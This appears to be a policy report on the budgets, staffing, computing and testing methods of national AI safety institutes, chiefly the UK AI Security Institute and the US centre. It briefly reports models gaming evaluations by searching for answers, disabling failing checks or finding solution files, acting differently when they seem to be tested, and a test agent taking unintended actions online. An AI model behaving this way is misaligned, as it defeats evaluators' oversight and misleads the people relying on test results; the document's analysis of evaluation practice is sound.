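# Budgets, staff and technical capacity of national AI safety institutes

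## What the eight bodies are and what testing an AI system takes

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and develop the methods for testing them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and France followed within about fifteen months. Institute staff examine models, sometimes before release, for abilities that could do serious damage, such as breaking into protected computer networks or giving useful advice on making a pathogen. The institutes generally cannot license or forbid a model, and developers work with them by agreement.

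The eight bodies differ widely in resources. The best-equipped institute writes its own tests and runs them on its own platform. Others borrow researchers and computers from a larger organisation or pay outside contractors to do the work. Kenya belongs to the same international network as the other seven but has no institute yet. How much a government can find out for itself about an AI system depends on its yearly budget, the engineers it employs, the computing power they can use and how willing developers are to give them access.

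### The eight bodies

| Country | Current name | Host body | Founded | Dedicated institute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | November 2023 | Yes |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Announced November 2023 | Yes |
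| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 | Yes |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | May 2024 | Yes, in an existing university centre |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | November 2024 | Yes |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | November 2024 | Yes |
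| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | None; two government offices steer four existing organisations | January 2025 | A federation without its own legal personality |
| Kenya | None | None; a special envoy represents the country | Not founded | No; proposed in a draft policy of July 2026 |

"Institute" here means any of the eight bodies, whatever its legal form. A host body is the agency, university or laboratory that houses an institute and whose staff or machines the institute may use.

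The British body (the "UK institute") was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. The American one (the "US centre") has changed its name twice. In June 2025 NIST (2025) told its advisers that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The centre still used that name when it assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. By late November 2026 its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, used the present name and said "SI" where the 2025 text said "AI". The centre otherwise has the same role, as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

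Kenya is a member of the network but has no laboratory. Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, represented it at the 2024 launch, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Thigo was still speaking for the government on the subject in September 2026, when Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) covered plans for a joint declaration with other countries. Kenya has had a Cabinet committee on AI since 30 June 2026, but CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* describes its job as steering strategy and coordinating ministries.

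The Kenyan government proposed a Kenya AI Safety Institute in a draft policy released for comment in July 2026. The Star (2026) reported that the institute would assess high-risk systems before they are widely deployed. Techpoint Africa lists its functions as model testing, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), benchmarking and incident tracking. The policy seems to be some way from taking effect. Whitehead (2026) reported on 4 December 2026, in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, that a Senate committee wanted AI legislation to wait for a national policy.

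### The network

The network originated at the AI Seoul Summit, where on 21 May 2024 a group of governments issued a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. It first met in San Francisco that November. The ten founding members were the eight countries above, Australia and the European Union. Kenya Daily Monitor's *Kenya Leads Africa's Participation in The International AI Safety Network Launch* (2024) describes the members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices", which could include a country without an institute.

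The United States was the first chair. According to NIST's fact sheet on the San Francisco launch (2024), American, British and Singaporean experts had already led a pilot joint exercise. In a joint exercise, several members test the same model with a shared method. The pilot used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model's parameters and test it without the developer's consent.

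After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"). Britain became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

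Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance for testers, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests that use existing question sets and that a computer can mark. These are cheaper than agentic tests, in which a model acts over many steps with tools such as a command line. The guidance leaves agentic tests largely to other publications, although many of its practices apply to them too. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network plans to give agents particular attention in its next guidance.

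### One agentic test from start to finish

An institute that tests whether a new model could break into a company's computers with little human help needs different people and equipment at each stage.

| Stage | Skill | Computing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the risk | Security specialists, threat analysts | Almost none | Sometimes secret information about attackers |
| Write tasks | Experienced hackers, software engineers | A few servers | Human experts to attempt the tasks for comparison |
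| Build sandbox and scaffold | Infrastructure and security engineers | Many isolated machines at once | Open-source tools |
| Obtain the model | Negotiators, lawyers, hosting engineers | Little if the developer hosts it; a great deal for a large open-weight model | Public interface, developer's agreement or downloaded parameters |
| Elicit | Machine-learning researchers | Many trial runs | Ideally fine-tuning and a version without safeguards |
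| Run repeated attempts | Engineers who can spot failed runs | Heavy | High usage limits |
| Read transcripts | People who know both hacking and models | A second model to scan the text | Complete records |
| Report | Researchers, statisticians | Almost none | Secure handling of dangerous details |

Specialists begin by tracing how an AI ability could lead to harm, and try to decide in advance which test results would be alarming. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, calls this risk modelling. The institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of a low score in another. Detailed risk modelling often needs highly sensitive information about attackers, which gives a government body an advantage over a university.

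The UK institute makes heavy use of "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. A program can check the flag, however many steps the model took to find it. People still have to design a target that is difficult but solvable and keep the solution private, because a model trained on the solution will score too high.

The Network also advises testers to divide a task collection into three parts: two to five tasks for first exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. An institute with 50 tasks might explore on 3, tune on 35 and reserve 12 for the final run. If the model solves half of those 12, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 12), or about 14 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 22% to 78%. Narrowing the interval to ten points either side would take about 96 reserved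 tasks. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a large collection can use a smaller tuning share, but a small team that can write only a few dozen good tasks will get an imprecise result.

Testers then put the model in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where it can run commands without touching real systems. They also use a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The UK institute has given away much of the software it uses for both, starting with a toolkit called Inspect in May 2024. A companion collection holds more than 200 ready-made tests.

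Free software provides only part of what an institute needs to test AI systems. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in June 2026, describes five layers of infrastructure. Besides the testing framework and the sandboxes, an institute needs a controlled gateway to model providers for auditing calls and limiting costs, a platform with the researchers' machines and data, and supercomputer-scale capacity for hosting the largest open-weight models. The UK institute spent two years building all this.

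A tester can get access to a model in three ways. Paying for the public interface is quick, but the developer's safeguards may block a hacking task, and the score then understates what the model can do. Early or deeper access depends on voluntary agreements, which NIST lists among the US centre's tasks; a developer has less reason to sign one with a body that can offer little expertise in return. An open-weight model needs no permission, but a tester who hosts it must supply the computing power and may degrade the model without noticing, through faulty settings or by compressing its parameters to save memory.

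Elicitation means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's full ability. It can be as simple as rewording an instruction or as demanding as fine-tuning, which means extra training on similar tasks. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. If testers tune a model on the same tasks that produce its final score, it looks more capable than it is, which is why they score it on the reserved set. In its account of its first year, the AI Security Institute said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated actor could.

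In the final run, cost depends mainly on the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) As an illustration, twelve tasks with ten attempts each and a budget of a million tokens per attempt could use 120 million tokens, while a thousand multiple-choice questions at 500 tokens each would use half a million. A bigger budget can also raise the score, an effect that testers call inference scaling, so if an institute limits tokens to save money, a low score may reflect that limit rather than the model's ability.

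The result also depends on the scoring rule. A model that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts at a task has an average score of 20%. Given five attempts, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once and about a 6% chance of succeeding in most of them. An institute worried about an attacker who can keep trying would use the 67% figure, while one interested in reliability would use one of the lower figures.

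After that, people have to read transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. The Network warns that models sometimes score points by searching for the answers online, disabling a failing check or finding a solution file left in the test environment. They may also behave differently when the input suggests that they are being tested. A second model can search thousands of transcripts for such signs, but staff must check its results against their own reading of a sample. The published report then gives the settings, the uncertainty and the limits of the test. The Canadian institute has argued for openness about purpose and methods, with exceptions for material such as cyberattack datasets.

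A multiple-choice test avoids most of this labour. Public question sets exist, the model needs no sandbox, and a short program can mark the answers. One competent engineer with an account at the model provider could run the test in days. The AI Security Institute estimated in its first year that light automated testing took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. It estimated that testing with hand-made elicitation and some expert probing took one to two weeks before any reporting, and that the most thorough testing took several weeks.

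INESIA, the French institute, advises testers with limited means to establish first which decision the result will inform, then to begin with light tests and run more thorough ones only if the first results warrant it. This is a sensible way to save resources, but it relies on the light tests to detect signs of a problem. The UK institute treated it as an open question whether quick tests miss abilities that slower ones would find, and an institute that has the resources only for quick tests has no way to check.

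### Comparing budgets and headcounts

Governments publish figures on their institutes in different forms, so the headline numbers can be badly misleading. For example, some figures are annual and others cover several years. At the San Francisco meeting, South Korea pledged $7.2 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images, and Australia pledged A$2.2 million, which NIST converted to $1.42 million. South Korea's pledge covered four years, at $1.8 million a year, while Australia's was annual. South Korea therefore pledged about 1.3 times as much per year, although its total was about five times as large.

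Currency conversion adds a smaller distortion. NIST's figure implies a rate of about 65 US cents to the Australian dollar in November 2024. At 70 cents, the same pledge would be worth US$1.54 million, although Australia would spend no more. Converted sums should therefore appear with the original figure, the exchange rate and the date of that rate, preferably the date of the announcement. Even then, a dollar buys more engineering time in some countries than in others.

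Some of an institute's funding does not add to its own capacity. If an institute receives $10 million and gives $6 million to universities and companies as grants or contracts, it has $4 million for its own staff and machines. The $6 million is pass-through funding and should be counted separately, though it may still buy good tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* describes four ways to develop tests: by government itself, with contractors, through grants to third parties, or by AI companies. When an institute pays for outside work, it gets a test, but much of the skill stays with the people who made it.

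Technical staff are the researchers and engineers who build, run or interpret tests. A headcount that also includes policy, legal and administrative staff can hide how few technical staff there are. People on loan from a host body count only for the share of their time that they give to the institute. The right figure for converting headcount into money is the all-in cost of a full-time employee, which is salary plus benefits, overhead and support, because salary alone understates what a team costs.

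Finally, a government may announce money that it never spends. Kenya's national AI strategy, which covers far more than safety, would cost 152 billion shillings, or about $1.18 billion at roughly 129 shillings to the dollar. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* reports that the government has not fully settled how to finance it. Audited accounts are the best evidence of spending, followed by approved budgets, which an institute may underspend, and then press releases.

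## Official accounts: the UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and a planned budget of £60 million (about $80 million) for 2026/27. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million. People also cite several other totals, some of which include the same money twice.

### The budget from 2023 to 2030

The institute began as a taskforce that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up in spring 2023 and modelled on Britain's COVID-19 vaccine unit. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) put its public funding at £100 million ($127 million) but gave no period. If the funding covered the two financial years from April 2023 to March 2025, it averaged £50 million a year.

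The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which hosts the institute, published its research plans in October 2025. They allocate the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years (DSIT, 2025). According to a footnote, the money is meant "to maintain current operations".

Funding first falls by 9% in cash terms, then stays flat while prices rise. The table converts it into 2025/26 prices under two illustrative inflation rates.

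| Financial year | Planned budget | Value at 2% inflation | Value at 3% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66m | £66.0m | £66.0m |
| 2026/27 | £60m | £58.8m | £58.3m |
| 2027/28 | £60m | £57.7m | £56.6m |
| 2028/29 | £60m | £56.5m | £54.9m |
| 2029/30 | £60m | £55.4m | £53.3m |

With annual inflation of 2–3%, the institute could buy 16–19% less in the last year of the plan than in 2025/26. To keep its 2025/26 purchasing power at 2% inflation, it would need about £277 million over the four years, about £37 million more than planned. At 3%, the shortfall would be about £44 million. It would be larger if AI specialists' pay rose faster than general prices.

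Most of the other organisations in the same plan do better. Funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which supports high-risk research, rises from £184 million to £400 million over the period, and funding for the National Measurement System rises from £130 million to £145 million. DSIT's total research budget grows faster than inflation. The institute's £240 million is about 0.4% of that budget.

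These figures are plans, and DSIT warns that actual spending may differ. The department can move money between years, reallocate underspends and cut programmes that perform poorly. The figures cover only its research budget, so they exclude any costs it books elsewhere, such as shared office services. The AI Security Institute advertises "£66m in funding per financial year" on its website, which fits 2025/26 but is higher than the original plan from April 2026 onwards.

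The institute passes on some of its money as grants, which it puts at more than £15 million, again without stating the period. If all of that came from a single year's £66 million, £51 million would remain for the institute's own work. Spread over three years, the grants would take about 8% of the budget. The institute also says it can "mobilize" the £15 million, so partners may supply part of it.

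### The October 2026 increase

John Healey, the chancellor, announced the extra money on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the "additional £120 million" will pay for testing new AI systems, research and the development of technical standards. The Treasury did not break the sum down into staff, computing and grants.

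Its entry for the institute does not give the years either, and the annual budget depends on them. £120 million spread over the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030 would add £40 million a year and bring the annual budget to £100 million. Spread over four years, starting in 2026/27, it would add £30 million a year and bring the budget to £90 million. With inflation at 2% a year, the 2029/30 budget would be worth 40% more in real terms than the 2025/26 budget in the first case and 26% more in the second.

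The period could be shorter, though the evidence is weak. The Treasury promised £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs, and Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) listed an extra £23 million for research on AI's economic impact. Neither account links the two figures, but if they describe the same programme, it runs for a little over two years. Over the same period, the institute's £120 million would be about £52 million a year.

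Whatever period the increase covers, about £37–44 million of it would only restore 2025/26 purchasing power through to 2030, which the earlier plan did not maintain. The remaining £76–83 million would be real growth.

The institute's share is also much smaller than the headline totals. In *Budget 2026*, Koopman (2026) reported more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms together. Reuters counted around £600 million in the announcement of 24 October, of which the institute gets a fifth. The largest item, £165 million, is for a biosecurity initiative with its own laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give that laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, but the Treasury mentions no such credits for the institute.

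### Why the totals conflict

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) reported that the institute had £360 million in government funding. This equals the £240 million planned for 2026/27 to 2029/30 plus the £120 million announced in October, but the article appeared five months before that announcement, so the match is probably a coincidence.

The newspaper did not explain its figure. It may cover the institute's whole life up to 2030. In that case, £240 million and £66 million account for the years from April 2025, which leaves £54 million for the earlier years. That is well below the £100 million that TIME reported, perhaps because the institute had not spent all of its first allocation by April 2025. The figure could also be £60 million a year for six years.

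The official plans for the five years from April 2025 to March 2030 total £306 million. The October money raises this to at most £426 million, if all of it falls within those years. Adding up every published figure gives £886 million, but that counts much of the money more than once.

The New York Times also compared the £360 million (about $480 million) with the roughly $10 million that the US centre was to receive in 2026, which suggests a ratio of 48 to 1. Comparing a single year's budget for each gives a ratio of about 8 to 1.

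### Headcount

The technical team had just over 30 researchers in spring 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. The best-dated figure since then is over 100 technical staff, from the department's annual report for the year to 31 March 2026 (DSIT, 2026). The team therefore roughly tripled in two years. The plan to "maintain current operations" came in the second year, so the budget as it stood before October 2026 left little room to keep growing at that pace.

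The New York Times reported that the institute had "roughly 100 employees" in all. This is hard to reconcile with the official figure, because the institute lists policy, operations and strategy teams in addition to its technical staff. The newspaper may have mistaken the technical headcount for the total. If so, the full headcount is higher than 100, but it is unclear by how much.

In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what the government was doing to strengthen the institute's capacity and resources. The government's answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2026), described the institute's partnerships, including agreements with the US centre and the Singaporean institute, but gave no figures for staff or funding.

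### Pay, recruitment and turnover

Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), the New York Times reported. Many turned down far larger offers from AI companies.

The AI Security Institute splits technical pay into a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", which is ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like. Its pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary but does not cover the allowance. Someone on £100,000, of which £60,000 was base salary, would get a pension contribution of £17,382, compared with £28,970 if the whole amount were base salary. Comparing headline salaries with those at a company therefore misses a sizeable benefit, but applying the pension rate to the full package overstates that benefit.

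A hundred technical staff at the £145,000 ceiling would cost £14.5 million, or £18.7 million with pension contributions on the full amount. The larger figure is 28% of the £66 million budget. This rough estimate leaves out employer taxes, leaders' higher salaries and any technical staff beyond the first hundred, but most staff presumably earn less than the ceiling. Much of the budget must go on other things, such as support staff, access to models, computing and outside research.

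The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Xander Davies, an American, leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for instance through Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or indefinite leave to remain.

Security vetting is a tighter constraint. Some jobs do not require it, but the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires at least ten. A specialist newly arrived from California could start on unclassified tests immediately but might have to wait years to work with the most sensitive information about attackers.

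The institute's leadership has changed quickly. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May 2026. Henry de Zoete was director by early September, and by the end of November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who both signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Jade Leung, chief technology officer since spring 2024, stepped back from that full-time job at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) cites personal circumstances and announces Leung's new roles as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The institute's careers page lists Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director.

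Turnover among ordinary engineers is harder to judge. Some told the New York Times that they saw the job as a "tour of duty" in government, which suggests they do not plan to stay for a whole career. If so, the institute would have to keep recruiting just to stay the same size.

### What "priority access" to computing means

The institute has "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of computing in two public programmes, the AI Research Resource and the exascale supercomputing programme. (An exascale machine can do a billion billion calculations per second.) The best-known machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which launched in July 2025. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document of 2023, presented Isambard-AI as the AI Research Resource.

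The £1.5 billion is the value of national programmes that also serve other researchers. It is 25 times the institute's planned annual budget, and the institute cannot spend it on anything else. Priority means that the institute's jobs should run before some other users' jobs. A comparison with another country's institute would require knowing how many chips the institute can use at once and for how many hours a year, and outsiders cannot work out either figure from its priority status.

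A place in the queue is most useful when the institute holds the model itself. It can host a large open-weight model, fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities, or train small models for research. Demand for such testing is likely to grow because developers, particularly Chinese ones, are releasing more of their models with open weights.

Public supercomputers are much less help with the leading closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because the institute does not have the parameters to load onto them. TIME reported that the government asked the companies for these parameters in 2023 and they refused. Officials dropped the request and later conceded in private that it had been a mistake. Instead, the institute's staff connect to the models on the developers' servers. Under a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or require testers to identify themselves,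 so that the companies could not watch the tests and adapt their models to pass.

When the institute tests a closed model, the developer largely sets the limits by deciding how early to open access, how many requests to allow and what to charge for them. The institute still needs its own machines for the sandboxes in which agents act, but these are mostly ordinary servers. An institute in a country without a supercomputer could in principle run the same test if the developer gave it the same access.

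Even a well-resourced institute can run unsafe tests. In the summer of 2026, an agent that the institute had deliberately given internet access took actions during a test that staff had not intended. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament that the institute had stopped all relevant activity, investigated and published the results. It is now restricting internet access, strengthening its sandboxes and adding real-time monitoring. Narayan also said that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented this and similar incidents at AI companies. The new safeguards will take engineering time, and the institute's original budget plan predates them.

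### Criticism of its size and powers

A common complaint is that public testers cannot keep up with the industry. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* quotes Wallich, who, with a colleague at the institute, helped develop AI training for more than 400 civil servants. Wallich thinks staff and investment for AI safety in public institutions are not growing as fast as private AI development. Reuters made a similar point about the October package, noting that Anthropic alone had over $12 billion in operating expenses the year before. The institute's extra £120 million, which covers an unstated period, is a little over 1% of that in total. Most of a developer's spending goes on building and running models, though, so the comparison reflects the industry's size more than the cost of good testing.

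The government has responded mainly with funding. In September Narayan promised to invest in the capacity to understand and control AI "in parallel" with the capacity to use it, and the £120 million followed about seven weeks later.

The institute has no legal power to demand a model or block a release, and more money would not change that. TIME observed in January 2025 that it had not yet shown that its tests made AI systems safer, partly because it often did not publish its results or what companies did about them. Ministers also had reason not to antagonise companies whose investment they wanted. The New York Times made the same point about secrecy in 2026 and added that the institute's researchers receive no information on how the leading models are trained. The institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both accounts could be partly right if companies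 disclose some of their safety work but not their training methods.

According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The minister replied that many of these images were illegal under existing law, which the government would enforce, and that further policy was under discussion. The case is weak evidence about the quality of the institute's testing, since the exchange does not establish that it had tested Grok for this problem. It is better evidence of the institute's limited powers, because staff could only have reported the fault even if they had found it.

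The most detailed criticism came on 18 November 2026 from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee calls the institute's work "invaluable" and attributes it to companies' voluntary cooperation and the institute's access to talent, both of which it wants to protect and strengthen. But it argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that anything will happen if the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee identifies ten gaps in British law and policy, including the lack of a legal right of access to models and the lack of a power to halt their deployment.

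Before that report, ministers had consistently defended the voluntary approach. Asked about binding powers, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave the same answer in April and described the institute's job as building evidence for government decisions. This approach is reasonable for faulty medical or financial products, which already have regulators, but less convincing for a model that could help someone break into computer networks, because much of the harm could come from users whom no sectoral regulator supervises.

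Some people want a stronger institute that is still not a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes an independent technical body, at arm's length from ministers, that would develop testing methods and support outside assessors. Parliament could give such a body a legal right of access to models and leave decisions about their release to someone else. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

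The committee has also had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, complained to de Zoete that the institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when MPs would be away. Representatives of the institute did give evidence on 13 October, the opening day of the committee's new inquiry (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). They appeared after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who told MPs that they had left over safety concerns.

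## Official accounts and press reports: the US centre

The US centre has $10–15 million a year, roughly a sixth to an eighth of the UK institute's budget, and probably about 30 staff. In 2026 it lost two directors within four months, and the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its test results. Congress is considering a bill that would allow its funding to double.

### Funding in 2026

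Congress appropriated $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports the same level of funding in both previous years, so inflation has been eroding its value. The $10 million is a ceiling, as the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes the appropriation as "up to" that amount.

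The money comes out of $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST, the centre's host body, according to a letter to Congress from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other signatories. More than four-fifths of that $55 million therefore pays for work outside the centre.

The centre also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies upgrade their technology. GSA (2024), which manages the fund, announced the money in July 2024. IFP spreads the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026 in its figures. Half of the loan plus the $10 million appropriation gives the "$15 million" that some accounts report for 2026.

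Official accounts suggest that the even split is only approximate. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* records a $4.3 million transfer from GSA for "IT modernization" in fiscal 2025 and none in fiscal 2026. If that transfer was part of the loan, the centre had probably received all the money before fiscal 2026 began and was then spending what remained. According to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, NIST had committed $6.2 million of the loan by April 2026, leaving $3.8 million. The fund also lists repayment at 20%, so NIST must repay at least some of the money.

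### The request for fiscal 2027

The president requested $27 million for the centre in the fiscal 2027 budget, $16 million more than its existing base of $11 million. The centre is the only part of NIST that the budget would expand. The request for NIST as a whole falls from $1.85 billion to $854 million.

About $11 million of the increase is for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and about $5 million is for research and published evaluations. NIST also breaks the increase down by what the money would buy:

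| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | $5.1m |
| Research contracts and grants | $3.8m |
| Other bought-in services | $2.7m |
| Equipment, maintenance and supplies | $2.4m |
| Communications, utilities and similar charges | $1.9m |
| Travel, transport and printing | $0.1m |

Less than a third of the increase would go on the centre's own staff, and nearly a quarter is pass-through funding. Equipment accounts for $1.8 million, far too little to buy a supercomputer like the ones the UK institute has priority access to.

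Gates and Szakal (2026), two NIST officials, gave the total as $28 million instead of $27 million in their presentation *NIST Budget Update*. The extra million is probably an accounting slip. NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17 million, and they seem to have added that full amount to the centre's $11 million base, although about $0.9 million of it covers inflation and similar adjustments across all of NIST's AI work.

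The $27 million is a request, which is only a proposal. The pending bill on the centre, H.R. 9363, would authorise $20 million. An authorisation is a law that sets up or continues a programme and usually states how much Congress may later provide. An agency can spend money only after an appropriation, which Congress normally passes each year. Even if the bill becomes law, Congress could still appropriate $10 million.

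Congress had not finished the fiscal 2027 appropriation in the summer of 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved the House version by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). On 16 June, Gates and Szakal listed the Senate's version and the reconciliation of the two as remaining steps. The House version gives NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the president requested, but that total does not determine the centre's share.

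The new fiscal year began on 1 October. When Congress has not passed appropriations by that date, agencies usually keep spending at the previous year's rate under a stopgap law. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year, so the centre had probably not received an increase by then. Once the loan runs out, $10 million would leave the centre with a third less than it had in 2026, by IFP's count.

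### Six times or eight times

In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the UK institute had "almost six times" the US centre's funding. Four months later ABC News put the centre's budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's. Neither outlet explained its calculation, but the two figures follow from different choices about which year of British funding to use and whether to count the American loan. The table uses a rate of $1.33 to the pound.

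| UK institute's planned budget | Ratio to $10m (appropriation only) | Ratio to $15m (with half the loan) |
|---|---|---|
| £66m ($88m), 2025/26 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| £60m ($80m), 2026/27 | 8.0 | 5.3 |

Transformer's figure matches a comparison of £66 million, the amount the UK institute still advertises, with $15 million for the US centre. ABC News's figure matches a comparison of £60 million with $10 million. Comparing £60 million with $15 million, a ratio of 5.3 to 1, best reflects what each body could spend in mid-2026. For regular funding, £60 million to $10 million, or 8 to 1, is the better comparison.

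Both ratios will soon be out of date. If the £120 million that the British government promised in October raises the UK institute's funding to £90–100 million a year, the institute will have 12 to 13 times as much as a US centre with $10 million, and between 4 and 5 times the requested $27 million.

### Staff

NIST does not publish a headcount for the centre. Its budget lists 93 positions for AI in 2026, but these cover all of NIST's AI work. Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times the centre's staff, but gives neither number. If Transformer counted only the UK institute's 100 or so technical staff, the centre has at most about 33 people. If it also counted policy and support staff, for a total of, say, 150, the centre has fewer than 50.

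The centre's budget makes the lower figure more likely. Each new job in the 2027 request would cost roughly $199,000 a year on average, made up of a salary of about $146,000 and another 37% for benefits. At that rate, 33 people would cost $6.6 million a year. Fifty would cost almost $10 million, which would use up the whole appropriation and leave only the loan for computing, contracts and other expenses. This estimate does not include contractors or staff borrowed from other parts of NIST.

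The request would add 34 positions, enough to double a staff of that size. By job title, 29 of them are technical, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. NIST assumes hiring will take time, so it budgets for only 25 full-time equivalents in the first year.

Pay is an obstacle to filling these jobs. The request budgets $143,913 or $169,279 for each technical specialist, depending on grade, while the UK institute pays staff below senior leadership up to about $195,000. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July that AI testers could easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop, Kratsios wants the centre to be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", a phrase that engineers at the UK institute also use.

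The centre's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer reports that the team is widely regarded as one of the strongest technical groups in Washington. ABC News reports departures but does not say how many people left or what their jobs were. In a team of about 30, losing three or four experienced testers would reduce the staff by about a tenth.

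### Directors, publication and the White House

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre, but the White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall took over the same month.

The White House may have gained a direct role in running the centre at about the same time. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that in about April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre.

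In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, part of its website that described testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that told the Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The order also gave one of those agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the power to decide when to share results with developers and researchers. According to NIST, the centre's mandate is to lead *unclassified* evaluations of national security risks, so the order placed an important part of government testing outside the centre.

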